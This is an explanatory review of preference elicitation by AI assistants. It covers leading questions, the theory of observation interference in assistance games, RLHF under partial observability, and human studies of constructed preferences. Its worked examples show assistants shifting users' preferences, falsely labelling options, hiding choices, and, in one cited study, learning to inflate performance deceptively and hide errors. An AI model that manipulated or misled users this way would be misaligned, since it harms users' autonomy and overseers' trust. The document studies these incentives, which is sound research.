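An assistant that updates its beliefs correctly can still gain information by changing what the person wants. After the strong beach photograph, 95% of people want the sea, so the assistant's uncertainty about what the person now wants falls from 1 bit to about 0.29. That is a gain of 0.71 bits before the person answers, compared with only 0.28 from the neutral question. If the assistant's score depends on how certain it is about the person's current preference, it will show the photograph.

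The photograph gives the assistant no information about what the person wanted before seeing it. The answer that follows adds almost none, because 80% of people who originally preferred the sea now say "sea", and so do 74% of those who originally preferred the mountains.

| Question | Total fall in uncertainty about the current preference | What the answer reveals about the current preference | What the answer reveals about the original preference |
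|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Weak photograph | 0.30 bits | 0.27 bits | 0.18 bits |
| Strong photograph | 0.77 bits | 0.06 bits | 0.004 bits |

The middle column of figures counts only the information that the answer adds after the photograph has had its effect. An assistant scored this way has no reason to make people predictable, because that leaves it less to learn, but it may have a reason to make them less predictable. If it is certain that someone wants the mountains, it learns nothing by asking them. If it first shows them a photograph that changes the minds of half of all people who want the mountains, it gains 0.28 bits from the next question.

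Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, used simple game worlds to compare a reward for certainty about the current state of the world with a reward for how far each observation moved the agent's belief from what it had predicted. They note that an agent with the second reward may cause chaotic events that it only partly understands, and so gain information while becoming less certain.

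In Rhinehart and colleagues' experiments, the agent with the information reward generally found moving objects and watched them without interfering. In a game where it could shoot approaching monsters, it turned until one was close, then kept it in view. The certainty agent shot more monsters, though fewer than agents trained to keep the world in familiar states. Another agent, rewarded for both familiarity and information, trapped a bouncing box against a wall but didn't freeze it. They suspect this was because the box's remaining movement kept supplying information. They also warn that agents rewarded for keeping the world stable might trap or destroy living things.

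Those agents dealt with boxes and monsters, but the incentive to make things predictable extends to people. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes how a platform can predict what users will do and then push them towards the prediction, which lowers its measured error without improving its forecasts. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) describes interfaces that act to minimise their own surprise, and notes that such an interface may "entrain the user to move predictably".

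### Scoring the original preference

A designer can remove both incentives by using the last column of the table. Let θ₀ be what the person wanted before the assistant did anything. The assistant then chooses the question q whose answer Y reveals the most about it:

I(θ₀; Y | q)

Changing the person's preference has no value in itself and makes the answer less informative, just as when payoffs are judged by the earlier preference. The neutral question therefore now scores higher than either photograph.

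The assistant may still change people as a side effect. Suppose another photograph makes answers 95% truthful instead of 80%, but also converts 10% of mountain-lovers. It reveals 0.56 bits about θ₀, twice as much as the neutral question, so the assistant shows it. As a result, one customer in twenty changes preference. The assistant gains nothing from those conversions. A version of the photograph that converted nobody would reveal 0.71 bits, and the assistant would choose it if it were available.

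To calculate this score, the assistant needs to know how a question changes people as well as how they answer. If θ′ is what the person wants after the question, then:

p(y | q, θ₀) = Σ_θ′ p(y | θ′) p(θ′ | θ₀, q)

The assistant cannot work out the last term from answers people give after seeing the photograph. If 77% of them say "sea", the photograph may have changed many of their minds, or 95% may have wanted the sea all along. The assistant needs to compare them with people who have not seen it. The designer also has to keep θ₀ fixed across conversations. If the designer resets θ₀ at the start of each one, an assistant that adds up its score over many conversations scores higher by leaving people hard to predict.

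People also change their minds without an assistant's influence. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people over three to five sessions which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up repeatedly, and on average people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. Some people seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both or neither, whereas scoring θ₀ always uses the earlier one.

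### Questions that people can answer easily

Researchers who developed these selection methods for robots were mostly concerned with wasted questions, not influence. Volume removal, a popular method in the late 2010s, chose the question expected to rule out the most candidate reward functions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which divides the range in half, but nobody can tell the two speeds apart. The paper proves that no question scores higher on this measure than one with identical options.

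They proposed information gain instead, and wrote it in a form that shows why it favours easier questions:

H(Y | q) − E_θ[H(Y | q, θ)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will get. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew what the person wanted, averaged over everything they might want. For the neutral holiday question, this gives the same 0.28 bits as before. For a question with two identical options, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The best questions have answers that the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

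Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects into baskets, and with 12 people on a real robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, and rated how easy each was on a seven-point scale. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions (p < 0.05).

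With an accurate response model, the same formula gives the leading question an information gain of zero, because the assistant is only 0.29 bits uncertain about the answer and would be just as uncertain if it knew what the person wanted. But in the model used in the study, people answer confidently because one option is much better for them. If they answer confidently because of the wording, the robot will mistake this for a strong preference. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is only as good as its model of the person.

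Newer methods add detail to that model. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (2026) assumes that people judge options more precisely when the options are close to their ideal, so it favours questions they can answer with confidence. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) also accounts for the chance that someone will answer at all.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) comes closer to modelling influence. Its response model includes how much each question draws a person's attention to each feature of the options, and the robot can use this model to direct that attention. These attention values are assumptions the robot itself sets before asking, not measurements.

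### When the response model is wrong

An assistant that wrongly believes 90% of people answer the leading question truthfully makes the same mistake whether it chooses questions for information or for payoff. It expects 0.53 bits from the leading question, so it always chooses it over the neutral one and learns nothing. It has no incentive to influence anyone, but it overrates a question that gets confident answers for reasons unrelated to θ.

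Abdulsamad and colleagues explain that information gain is especially fragile here because the same response model predicts the answers and interprets them. The method therefore favours questions that look informative according to the model, whether or not they are. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, make a similar point about any method that uses one model both to choose its data and to learn from it. In one of their tests, a program with a wrong model had to locate the sources of signals, and the error of the standard information-gain method rose slightly during the experiment. Their own rule also favours data that resemble the cases the model will later be used on and that offset its existing errors. It did better than standard information gain and random selection in all three test settings.

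Another remedy is to trust every answer less. Abdulsamad and colleagues find the best method for the worst case, in which the true process may differ from the model by a limited amount. The resulting update raises the response probabilities to a power α between 0 and 1:

b_y(θ) ∝ b(θ) p(y | q, θ)^α

With α = 0.5, an answer that would normally raise a belief from 50% to 80% raises it only to 67%. In a simulated comparison of two products, where the data varied more than the model assumed, the best choice of α reduced the average error from 0.106 to 0.071. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) uses a related method that performs about as well as the standard one when the model is right and tends to do better when the model is wrong.

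This kind of caution would not correct the holiday assistant's mistake, because it discounts the neutral question too. With α = 0.5, robust information gain is 0.32 bits for the leading question and 0.15 bits for the neutral one. The designer would have to tell the assistant that it understands answers to leading questions less well.

### Moral preferences and the order of questions

In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested how often careful selection beats asking questions at random. They used simulated people, 50 in each setting, who answered up to 50 comparisons. One selection method chose the comparison closest to the boundary between the two predicted answers, and the other was a Bayesian method that maximised information gain. The simulations violated three common assumptions: that preferences are stable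 and don't depend on the order of questions, that the learner uses the right kind of model, and that answers contain little noise.

| Broken assumption | What the researchers simulated | Result compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Preferences changed once, after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons | With 5 features, the Bayesian method often recovered and did better. With 10 features and a later change, both methods often did no better or did worse |
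| Right kind of model | People used if-then rules, combined features or used features hidden from the learner | The advantage shrank or disappeared as the mismatch grew |
| Little noise | Noise affected each answer | The Bayesian method still did better |
| Little noise | Noise affected the preference behind each answer | Neither method did better at almost any noise level |

Selecting questions for information did worst after a late change because the later questions were based on answers that no longer applied. Keswani and colleagues list sensitivity to question order among the assumptions that can fail, but their simulated preferences changed at a preset point regardless of which questions came before. The results therefore don't show what happens when a question causes the change. Random selection might have a further advantage in that case, since it would not favor questions that make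 people predictable.

*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) studies online tools that match voters to parties, and warns that a platform's designer could order questions to exploit priming, fatigue and the extra weight people give to early questions. Its own analysis of order covers voters skipping later questions, but doesn't examine whether earlier questions change their later answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, plan sequences of questions to reduce uncertainty as much as possible over the whole conversation. Despite the title, they assume that each person has a fixed preference and that, given this preference, one answer doesn't affect the next. If the holiday assistant made the same assumption and asked its neutral question twice, it would expect the second answer to add 0.18 bits, and after hearing "sea" both times it would be 94% sure that the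 person wanted the sea. But if people repeat themselves just to be consistent, the second answer adds nothing and the assistant should still be only 80% sure.

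## Can an assistant that shares the person's goals still have reason to distort a choice?

People reveal what they want through their choices as well as their answers. An assistant that controls how the options appear can therefore use a choice as a query, and it may learn more if it misrepresents the options. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that even an assistant that has exactly the person's goals and updates its beliefs correctly can have a reason to misrepresent the options for this purpose.

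### What each player can see

In the original assistance game, both players see the state of the world and only θ is hidden. Emmons and colleagues study a version in which each player may see only part of the state, the partially observable assistance game (POAG):

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, {Ω^H, Ω^R}, O, P₀, γ⟩

Ω^H and Ω^R are the sets of observations that the person and the assistant can receive. O(o^H, o^R | s′, a^H, a^R) is the probability that they receive observations o^H and o^R, given the new state s′ and both actions. The rest of the model is the same as before, and θ still never changes. Because O depends on the assistant's action, the assistant can affect what the person sees.

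An action *interferes with observations* if another action would have the same effect on the world and earn the same immediate reward, but give the person a more informative view. "More informative" is used in Blackwell's sense, meaning that the person could reproduce the less informative view by garbling the more informative one. A robot that blocks someone's view because it has to carry a tray past them isn't interfering, because no equivalent action would have shown them more.

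This definition judges each action in isolation. Emmons and colleagues also define interference for a whole policy, which accounts for how the assistant's actions depend on what it has seen. Suppose a display shows a random negative number when it is cold and a random positive number when it is warm, and the assistant overwrites this with its own estimate of the temperature. Showing "12" is interference when judged as a single action, because a display that always showed 12 would reveal nothing. But someone who knows the assistant's policy may learn more from the 12 than from the random number, and then the policy as a whole does not interfere.

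### A false choice between two machines

In the paper's central example, a user has to pick one of two machines in a computing cluster. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs) and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by AMD or Intel. The user cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about AMD versus Intel. The assistant knows neither preference, but it can watch the user choose. Later it has to pick a GPU or a CPU machine for the user, and it earns 10 if the user prefers that type and 0 otherwise.

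The user scores 1 for choosing a CPU machine of the make they favour, or a GPU machine if they favour GPUs, and 0 otherwise. If both machines on offer are CPU machines and the assistant displays them honestly, the user's choice shows whether they prefer AMD or Intel, which doesn't help with the later job. The assistant can instead make one of them look like a GPU machine. The user then reveals the preference that matters for that job, but may end up with the make they like less.

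Suppose that both preferences are evenly split and unrelated to each other, and that the false label gives no clue to the make. The four ways of playing the game then have these expected rewards:

| What happens when both machines are CPU machines | User's choice | Later job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest display, and the user picks their favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False GPU label, and the user picks what looks best | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
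| Honest display, and the user picks by a code that reveals GPU or CPU | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Honest display, and the user picks their favourite and also states GPU or CPU | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The assistant distorts the options to make the user's choice informative. It has no reason to prefer that the user choose the "GPU" machine, because the later job is worth 10 either way.

The holiday assistant could use the same trick. Suppose the person first picks one of two mountain huts for a day out, and getting the one they like better is worth 1. With an honest list, the outing is worth 1 and the holiday an expected 5, for a total of 6. If the assistant falsely lists one hut as a beach hut, the person's choice reveals whether they want the sea or the mountains. The outing is then worth 0.5 on average and the holiday 8, for a total of 8.5.

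### What it means to act naively

The false label is useful only because the user won't use the choice itself to communicate their preference. Emmons and colleagues say that a person *acts naively* if, whenever their choice can't affect how the state of the world changes, they pick whatever earns the most immediate reward. Such a person may be intelligent, but they won't accept a worse machine to tell the assistant what they prefer.

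According to the paper's Proposition 5.2, there is a POAG in which, for every optimal pair of strategies, either the person does not act naively, or the assistant interferes with observations through its actions and its overall policy, or both. In at least one of that game's optimal pairs, the person acts naively and the assistant interferes. This remains true even if the assistant observes nothing the person doesn't and can send the person any message. Such messages don't help, because the person has the information the assistant lacks.

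Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair involves no interfering actions. The two results are compatible because, in the proof of the second, the assistant switches to the honest action and the person responds as though they had seen the distorted version. Here, the user would have to look at two CPU machines, imagine that the first is a GPU machine, and choose accordingly. Emmons and colleagues consider this code, shown in the third row of the table, implausible because the two players would need to have agreed on it beforehand.

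A code is easier to establish when using it leaves the person no worse off. Lazarski and Fisac prove that a person and a robot can then arrive at one after a single round of reasoning about each other. Their block-builder can signal without loss because two placements are equally good for one of the shapes. The machine user can't, because following the code gives them the wrong make half the time. If they didn't care about the make, they would lose nothing by following the code, and doing so would even count as acting naively.

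A pair could also learn a code through repeated play, but this may be slow. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues propose two methods. In the more general one, the person runs an algorithm that plans for both players and then carries out their own half of the plan. The guaranteed limit on the shortfall per round, measured against 63% of the reward from the best fixed pair of strategies, shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4) over T rounds, so making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. A faster method also requires the pair to agree beforehand on how to translate the person's actions into strategies for the assistant.

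Expecting people to signal on purpose is also risky. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that in any game with a shared payoff, a robot that looks for deliberate teaching in ordinary behaviour does no better than one that takes deliberate teaching literally, and may do worse. The paper also tests both kinds of robot on data from 60 people who moved through a grid with dangerous tiles. Some participants earned points only for their own moves, while others knew that a learner would study their route. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching was no better than the literal one at inferring which tiles were dangerous. Milli and Dragan attribute this to differences in how much people teach. An assistant that expected users to follow the GPU code would face the same difficulty.

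### Why not simply ask?

The last row of the table does better than both the trick and the code. Theorem 5.3 in the paper shows more generally that any POAG with free, unlimited two-way communication has an optimal pair of policies in which the person acts naively and assumes the assistant is honest, and the assistant never interferes.

Emmons and colleagues accept that asking is reasonable when the assistant has one decision to make, but they have in mind an assistant with many decisions, whose user would find it cumbersome to answer a question about each. The example doesn't include this burden. If answering a question reduces the payoff by c, asking gives a payoff of 11 − c, so the false label is better only if c is more than 0.5.

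The argument about many decisions is weaker than it looks, because θ is fixed. The assistant needs to ask about GPUs only once, and asking takes the same effort however many later jobs use the answer. Asking becomes cumbersome when the assistant has to learn many preferences that each matter only a little. The incentive to distort a choice is therefore strongest for software that observes its users almost entirely through their clicks, and weaker for software that already talks with them.

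### Is the user deceived?

Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. They prove that someone who knows the policy and the rules of the game can calculate the correct probability of each state from what they have seen. If the assistant changes its policy between games, the person also needs to know how it does so, though an accurate prior over possible policies is enough. In these cases, interference makes the person less sure of the facts but doesn't make them confidently wrong.

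The trick can still work on such a person. Suppose half of all choices really are between a GPU and a CPU machine, and the assistant makes the other half look the same. A user who knows this treats every GPU label as 50% reliable. If they favour GPUs, the machine labelled "GPU" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to them, and the other is worth 0.5, since it is a CPU machine of unknown make. If they favour CPUs, the values are 0.25 and 0.5. In both cases they choose by the label, so their choice reveals their preference even though they believe nothing false.

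This depends on some of the GPU machines being real. If none were, a user who knew the policy would ignore the labels, and the assistant would learn nothing from their choice. A user who didn't know the policy would still choose by the label.

The assistant therefore has much the same incentive whatever the user knows, but the assurance that nobody is deceived depends on the user knowing the assistant's policy. Few people know the policy of the software they use, let alone how its developers will update it. Even in simple laboratory games, people infer too little from what others leave out. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders decided whether to disclose what they knew to a receiver. Senders withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Someone who makes that mistake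 would probably also trust a false GPU label.

### Hiding options to pass on information

An assistant may also interfere because it knows something the user doesn't and has no better way to communicate it. Without such private information, the assistant can have a reason to reveal more. In one example, it has to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use Nvidia's graphics chips, on a machine where logging is switched off. The installation works half the time. The user then gets 1 for running an experiment if the installation worked, −2 for running it if the installation failed, and 0 for not running it. Without a log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so the user doesn't run it. With a log, the user runs it only when the installation worked, which gives an expected value of 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches logging on, even though the log sometimes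 reveals that its installation failed.

In another example, the user asks for a list of available CUDA versions. Only some of the ten versions are available, and only the assistant can see which ones are compatible with the user's other software. Installing a version that is both available and compatible scores 1, and anything else scores 0. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove any versions from the list. If six are available and three of those are compatible, a user with the full list succeeds half the time. If the assistant hides the incompatible versions, the user always succeeds.

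In every optimal policy pair for this game, the assistant takes interfering actions, and the user can behave exactly as if the list were complete. The assistant chooses what to hide based on what it knows, so the shortened list contains information that the full list lacks. Neither list is a garbling of the other, and the policy as a whole does not interfere, so this is consistent with the theorem that free information never hurts. Emmons and colleagues prove that every POAG has an optimal policy pair with no interference at the policy level, which extends the theorem to two players who share a goal. Their result does not cover the machine example if the user acts naively, because the user is then not free to play their part in the honest solution.

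An assistant that can send the person unlimited messages no longer needs to hide anything for this purpose. Emmons and colleagues doubt that messages would fully remove this need in practice, since reading them takes time and people may misunderstand them.

### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The remaining reason applies even if neither player has private information. Suppose a user has to run a command with one of two flags, which are settings that change what the command does. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can show the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary, which says only which flag is better. The summary is interference, because anyone with the manual could write it.

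The user is Boltzmann-rational, so they choose the better flag with probability exp(βv) / (exp(βv) + 1), where v is how much they expect to gain from it. With β = 1, the manual earns them

½ × 7 × e⁷/(e⁷ + 1) + ½ × 1 × e/(e + 1) ≈ 3.86

With the summary, they know only that the better flag is worth 4 on average, and they earn

4 × e⁴/(e⁴ + 1) ≈ 3.93

A user with the manual almost never makes a mistake when 7 is at stake, but picks the wrong flag 27% of the time when only 1 is at stake. A user with the summary treats every choice as moderately important and is wrong less than 2% of the time.

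The advantage of the summary depends on how error-prone the user is:

| β | Full manual | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.71 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 2 | 3.94 | 4.00 |

Below a β of about 0.77, the user does better with the manual. So in this game the assistant should simplify things for fairly careful users and give full details to the most careless ones, which is the opposite of what most people would expect. Emmons and colleagues prove that this holds more generally for single decisions. Extra information does not make the person worse off if β is small enough, but if β is large enough, they do worse when they learn only how much better the best option is.

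They motivate the example by noting that a manual is longer and easier to misread, but length does not enter the calculation. The summary comes out ahead only because Boltzmann-rational people are careless when they know that little is at stake. A different model of error could give a different answer. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) assumes instead that attention takes effort, and that a well-meaning adviser ignores this effort when judging how well the person does. It shows that full information is guaranteed to be best only when there is a single issue to consider. With several, the adviser may withhold some information so that the person attends to the rest.

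Some evidence from real users suggests that selective disclosure can help. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) trains a program to show people supporting information only when the predicted improvement in their decision is large enough. On benchmark data sets, this worked better than always or never showing the information. In two user studies, people could also make better decisions when the program controlled whether they saw the information than when they controlled this themselves, although the advantage varied between tasks. People may have been less willing to follow information that arrived automatically than information they had requested. The program withheld information but didn't falsify any, so the studies provide little evidence about false labels.

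### The product experiment

Emmons and colleagues simulated a game that combines private information with human error. Each of five products has two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The person sees the first attribute of every product. The assistant sees the second attribute of some of them and can hide products before the person chooses. However many products it hides, its best policy is to hide those with the lowest second attribute, counting an attribute it can't see as 0.5.

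The experiments used 30,000 trials for each setting. In one, the assistant could see two of the second attributes, and the person's β varied from 0.01 to 100. When β was low, the person chose almost at random, and the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice for them. As β rose, the person chose more accurately, so hiding products wasted more of what they knew, and the assistant had to weigh that loss against the value of its own information.

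They also varied how much the assistant could see. With no private information, each extra hidden product lowered the reward. With more private information, it was worth hiding more. For a person who always picks the product with the best visible attribute, one can calculate the expected rewards exactly:

| Products hidden | Assistant sees 0 attributes | Assistant sees 2 | Assistant sees 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
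| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.33 |

If the assistant saw all five second attributes and the two players could pool what they knew, they would pick the best product and earn about 1.48. Hiding products achieves a little over half of the possible improvement from 1.33 to 1.48.

The simulation doesn't include a preference that the assistant has to learn, so it doesn't test the incentive in the machine example. Emmons and colleagues leave that to future work, along with experiments on real people.

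### What if the reward isn't really shared?

All these results assume that the assistant's reward includes everything the person cares about. In the machine example, the user loses 0.5 on their own choice because of the false label, and the assistant accepts this because it counts the loss and the later gain on the same scale. If the user also dislikes being misled, by an amount m, the false label earns 10.5 − m. The assistant should prefer an honest display when m is more than 4.5, even if it cannot ask. If the designer leaves m out of the reward, the assistant will use the false label however much the user minds.

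The game also rules out any effect on θ. Without that restriction, a user who keeps seeing GPU machines on offer might start to want one. A reward based on the user's later preferences could then favour the label for the same reason that the beach photograph was attractive.

The logging example turns out differently if the system's objective is approval. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study reinforcement learning from human feedback when the people giving the feedback see only part of what happened. They prove that under certain conditions the training is guaranteed to produce systems that deceptively inflate their performance, overjustify their behaviour to make an impression, or both. In one of their examples, as Emmons and colleagues describe it, the system has an incentive to hide error messages, whereas the assistant that shares the user's reward switches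 the log on.

An observer who catches an assistant hiding something can't tell from that alone whether it shares the person's goals. Developers usually can't tell by comparing its behaviour with the optimal policy either, because computing optimal policies for these games is intractable in general. Emmons and colleagues expect real systems to interfere for a mixture of good and bad reasons, and suggest that these systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

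## How much do questions change people's answers, preferences and later behaviour?

The examples so far used numbers chosen for convenience, with the beach photograph converting 90% of mountain-lovers and the leading question getting 95% of people to say "sea". Experiments on people mostly find smaller effects. Depending on the experiment, the effect is on what people say, what they want, or what they do later.

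These experiments test only whether a question can change people. They don't by themselves show that an asker has an incentive to influence anyone, because researchers wrote the questions in advance and no program chose between them to raise its own score.

### Changing only the wording

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which groups differed only in the question they answered. Participants first learned a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short routes. Because they already knew the point values, the question's wording could change how they reported a preference but not what they had been told to want.

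Two sensible ways to compare routes are to add up the points each route collects and to measure how far each move fell short of the best move available. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its goal does well by the first standard and badly by the second.

| Question | Standard the researchers hoped to encourage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Comparison group |
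| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Points collected | Small shift towards it (p < 0.05) |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Quality of the moves | No significant shift |

Nine people answered each version. In a follow-up with ten people per version, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, and tried the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped this wording would make people consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected. It had no significant effect of that kind, but it unintentionally caused a significant shift towards judging the quality of the moves.

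The statistical test compares individual answers, not people, so a few unusual participants in a group of nine or ten could have produced differences of this size. Other methods had stronger effects. When the researchers displayed each route's score by one of the two standards, without telling anyone to use it, answers moved clearly towards that standard (p < 0.01, with about 40 people per group). Training people to apply a standard in the same game also moved their answers towards it (p < 0.01, with ten per group).

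Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to influence the answers. If people don't answer as an algorithm's response model assumes, a designer can change either the model or how people answer. In the original game, reward functions learned from the reworded questions led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the neutral question. As with the slanted holiday question, influencing the answers can make them more informative about θ. But the unintended shift shows how hard it is to predict a new wording's effect, and a designer who predicts it wrongly will have an inaccurate response model.

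### Ratings of reworded requests

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the ratings used to train chatbots do not record a settled preference. As part of their case, they asked 15 people to rate from 1 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer certain requests. Two requests each appeared in two versions with the same meaning. The average rating differed between versions by 17.7 points, taking the mean of the two pairs. The mean effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.64. (Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.)

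This is weak evidence. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant (p = 0.025). About 13% of participants, which would be two people, changed a rating by 15 points or more. That is hard to reconcile with an average shift of 17.7, unless those two people's ratings moved across most of the scale or most of the others' moved by almost 15 points in the same direction. The researchers also reworded the request people were rating, not the question that asked for the rating. They give one example of rewording the question itself, from "How much do you like this answer?" to "How much do you prefer this response?", but report no separate result for it.

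One of the survey's pairs, about how to reverse-engineer an app, also appears in PluriHarms, a larger set of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyse. The table shows the three PluriHarms pairs they judged to have the same meaning. Between 90 and 100 people rated each one on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Subject of the request | Mean rating, first version | Mean rating, second version | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
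|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

When the app request was reworded, more than a fifth of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but the average moved by only 1.1 points, so the increases and decreases nearly cancelled out. An asker could not use that rewording to push ratings in one direction. The second version of the reactor request, however, lowered the average by about 15 points.

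Some of these changes might have occurred without any rewording. In another dataset, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical request twice, so the data can't show how much of the individual variation comes from the wording. All of this is evidence that people's answers changed, but it doesn't show whether their views of the requests changed, or for how long.

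### Preferences that depend on how one asks

A more radical explanation for unstable answers, from psychology, is that people often have no preference until someone asks for it. Paul Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews two decades of research on this idea. It opens with a story about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the evidence fits the third umpire, whereas the usual assistance game treats people like the first, who reports a fact with some error.

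His main evidence is the preference reversal, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein demonstrated in a Las Vegas casino, among other places. Gamblers considered two bets:

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | Pays 12 chips (11 times in 12) | Costs 24 chips (once in 12) |
| Long shot | Pays 79 chips (twice in 12) | Costs 5 chips (10 times in 12) |

Each bet is worth 9 chips on average. When people had to choose one, they picked the two about equally often. When they were asked for their lowest selling price for each bet, about 88% priced the long shot higher, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. An assistant that could ask for either a choice or a price could therefore influence which bet the person seemed to prefer.

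According to Slovic, people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. When they choose between bets, they give the odds more weight. In a later experiment, about 90% of preference reversals arose because choosing and pricing gave different answers, and only 10% because people's preferences were circular. Reversals were also less common for prizes such as cinema passes or restaurant meals than for money (24% compared with 41%). This fits the idea that people give money prizes more weight when they have to answer in money.

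Economists tried to eliminate preference reversals. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' experiments and still found reversals after controlling for them. Later researchers did eliminate reversals in experimental markets where people made repeated decisions, saw the results and were heavily penalised for inconsistency. People can therefore learn to answer consistently, but someone who books one holiday a year gets little practice.

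In a preference reversal, what people report changes within a single session. Slovic doesn't treat the choice as the true preference and the price as an error. The experiments don't settle whether people have a stable preference that they report differently in choices and prices. If they do, a response model that includes both kinds of question could recover it. If they don't, an assistant can't correct for the effect of its question, because there is no earlier preference to recover.

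### How long does a constructed preference last?

Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, measured preferences during and after a decision. They asked 28 students to imagine looking for a marketing job and to rate how desirable various job features would be. The students then chose between two offers, one with a short commute and a private office, the other with a higher salary and more holiday. They rated the features again immediately after choosing and a week later.

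By the time the students had chosen a job, they rated its good features as better and its bad features as less important than they had before. Earlier experiments by some of the same researchers suggest that most of this shift happens while people are still deciding, so it isn't just an attempt to justify the choice afterwards. Asking people to choose may therefore change how much they want each option.

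A week later, the desirability ratings were not significantly different from their original levels. In a second experiment, with 82 students, the ratings had returned to their original levels within 15 minutes. In the first experiment, the importance students gave to the weak points of their chosen job recovered less well. It fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was still only 4.8 a week later. Before the final ratings in that experiment, students read that both companies had moved out of state, so they no longer had a choice to defend. People who take the job might keep the change longer.

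This is the clearest evidence in this group that a preference changed, but the change was temporary. A temporary change can still raise a travel assistant's score if the score depends on how satisfied someone says they are at the end of the conversation. The shift is likely to be strongest then, which may be months before the holiday. A shift that lasts 15 minutes would not raise a score based on how much the person enjoys the trip.

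### Helping people work out what they want

Sometimes people have no preference because they don't know enough to form one. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) gives the example of someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread. If an assistant asks what lug depth they want, they can't give a useful answer. The assistant first has to explain how tread affects grip on different terrain or show them some boots.

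Their model divides a product's features into three kinds, using terms from economics. People can state a preference about a *search* feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they know what they want from an *experience* feature, and they need an explanation of a *credence* feature, such as the difference between two fabrics. The same feature can be of different kinds for different people.

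Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI agent. Each person saw questions about ten features, such as price, neckline and material, and could answer each one, ask for examples or ask for a technical explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, although 28% had described themselves as very familiar with sweaters. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation.

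Saracay and colleagues conclude that a good assistant should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. An assistant that assumes its user is an expert has reason to ask a long list of questions, many of which the user may have no basis for answering. In their benchmark with simulated shoppers, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, helped users find the right item 94% of the time when it had all their preferences in advance, but 28% of the time when it had five turns to elicit them.

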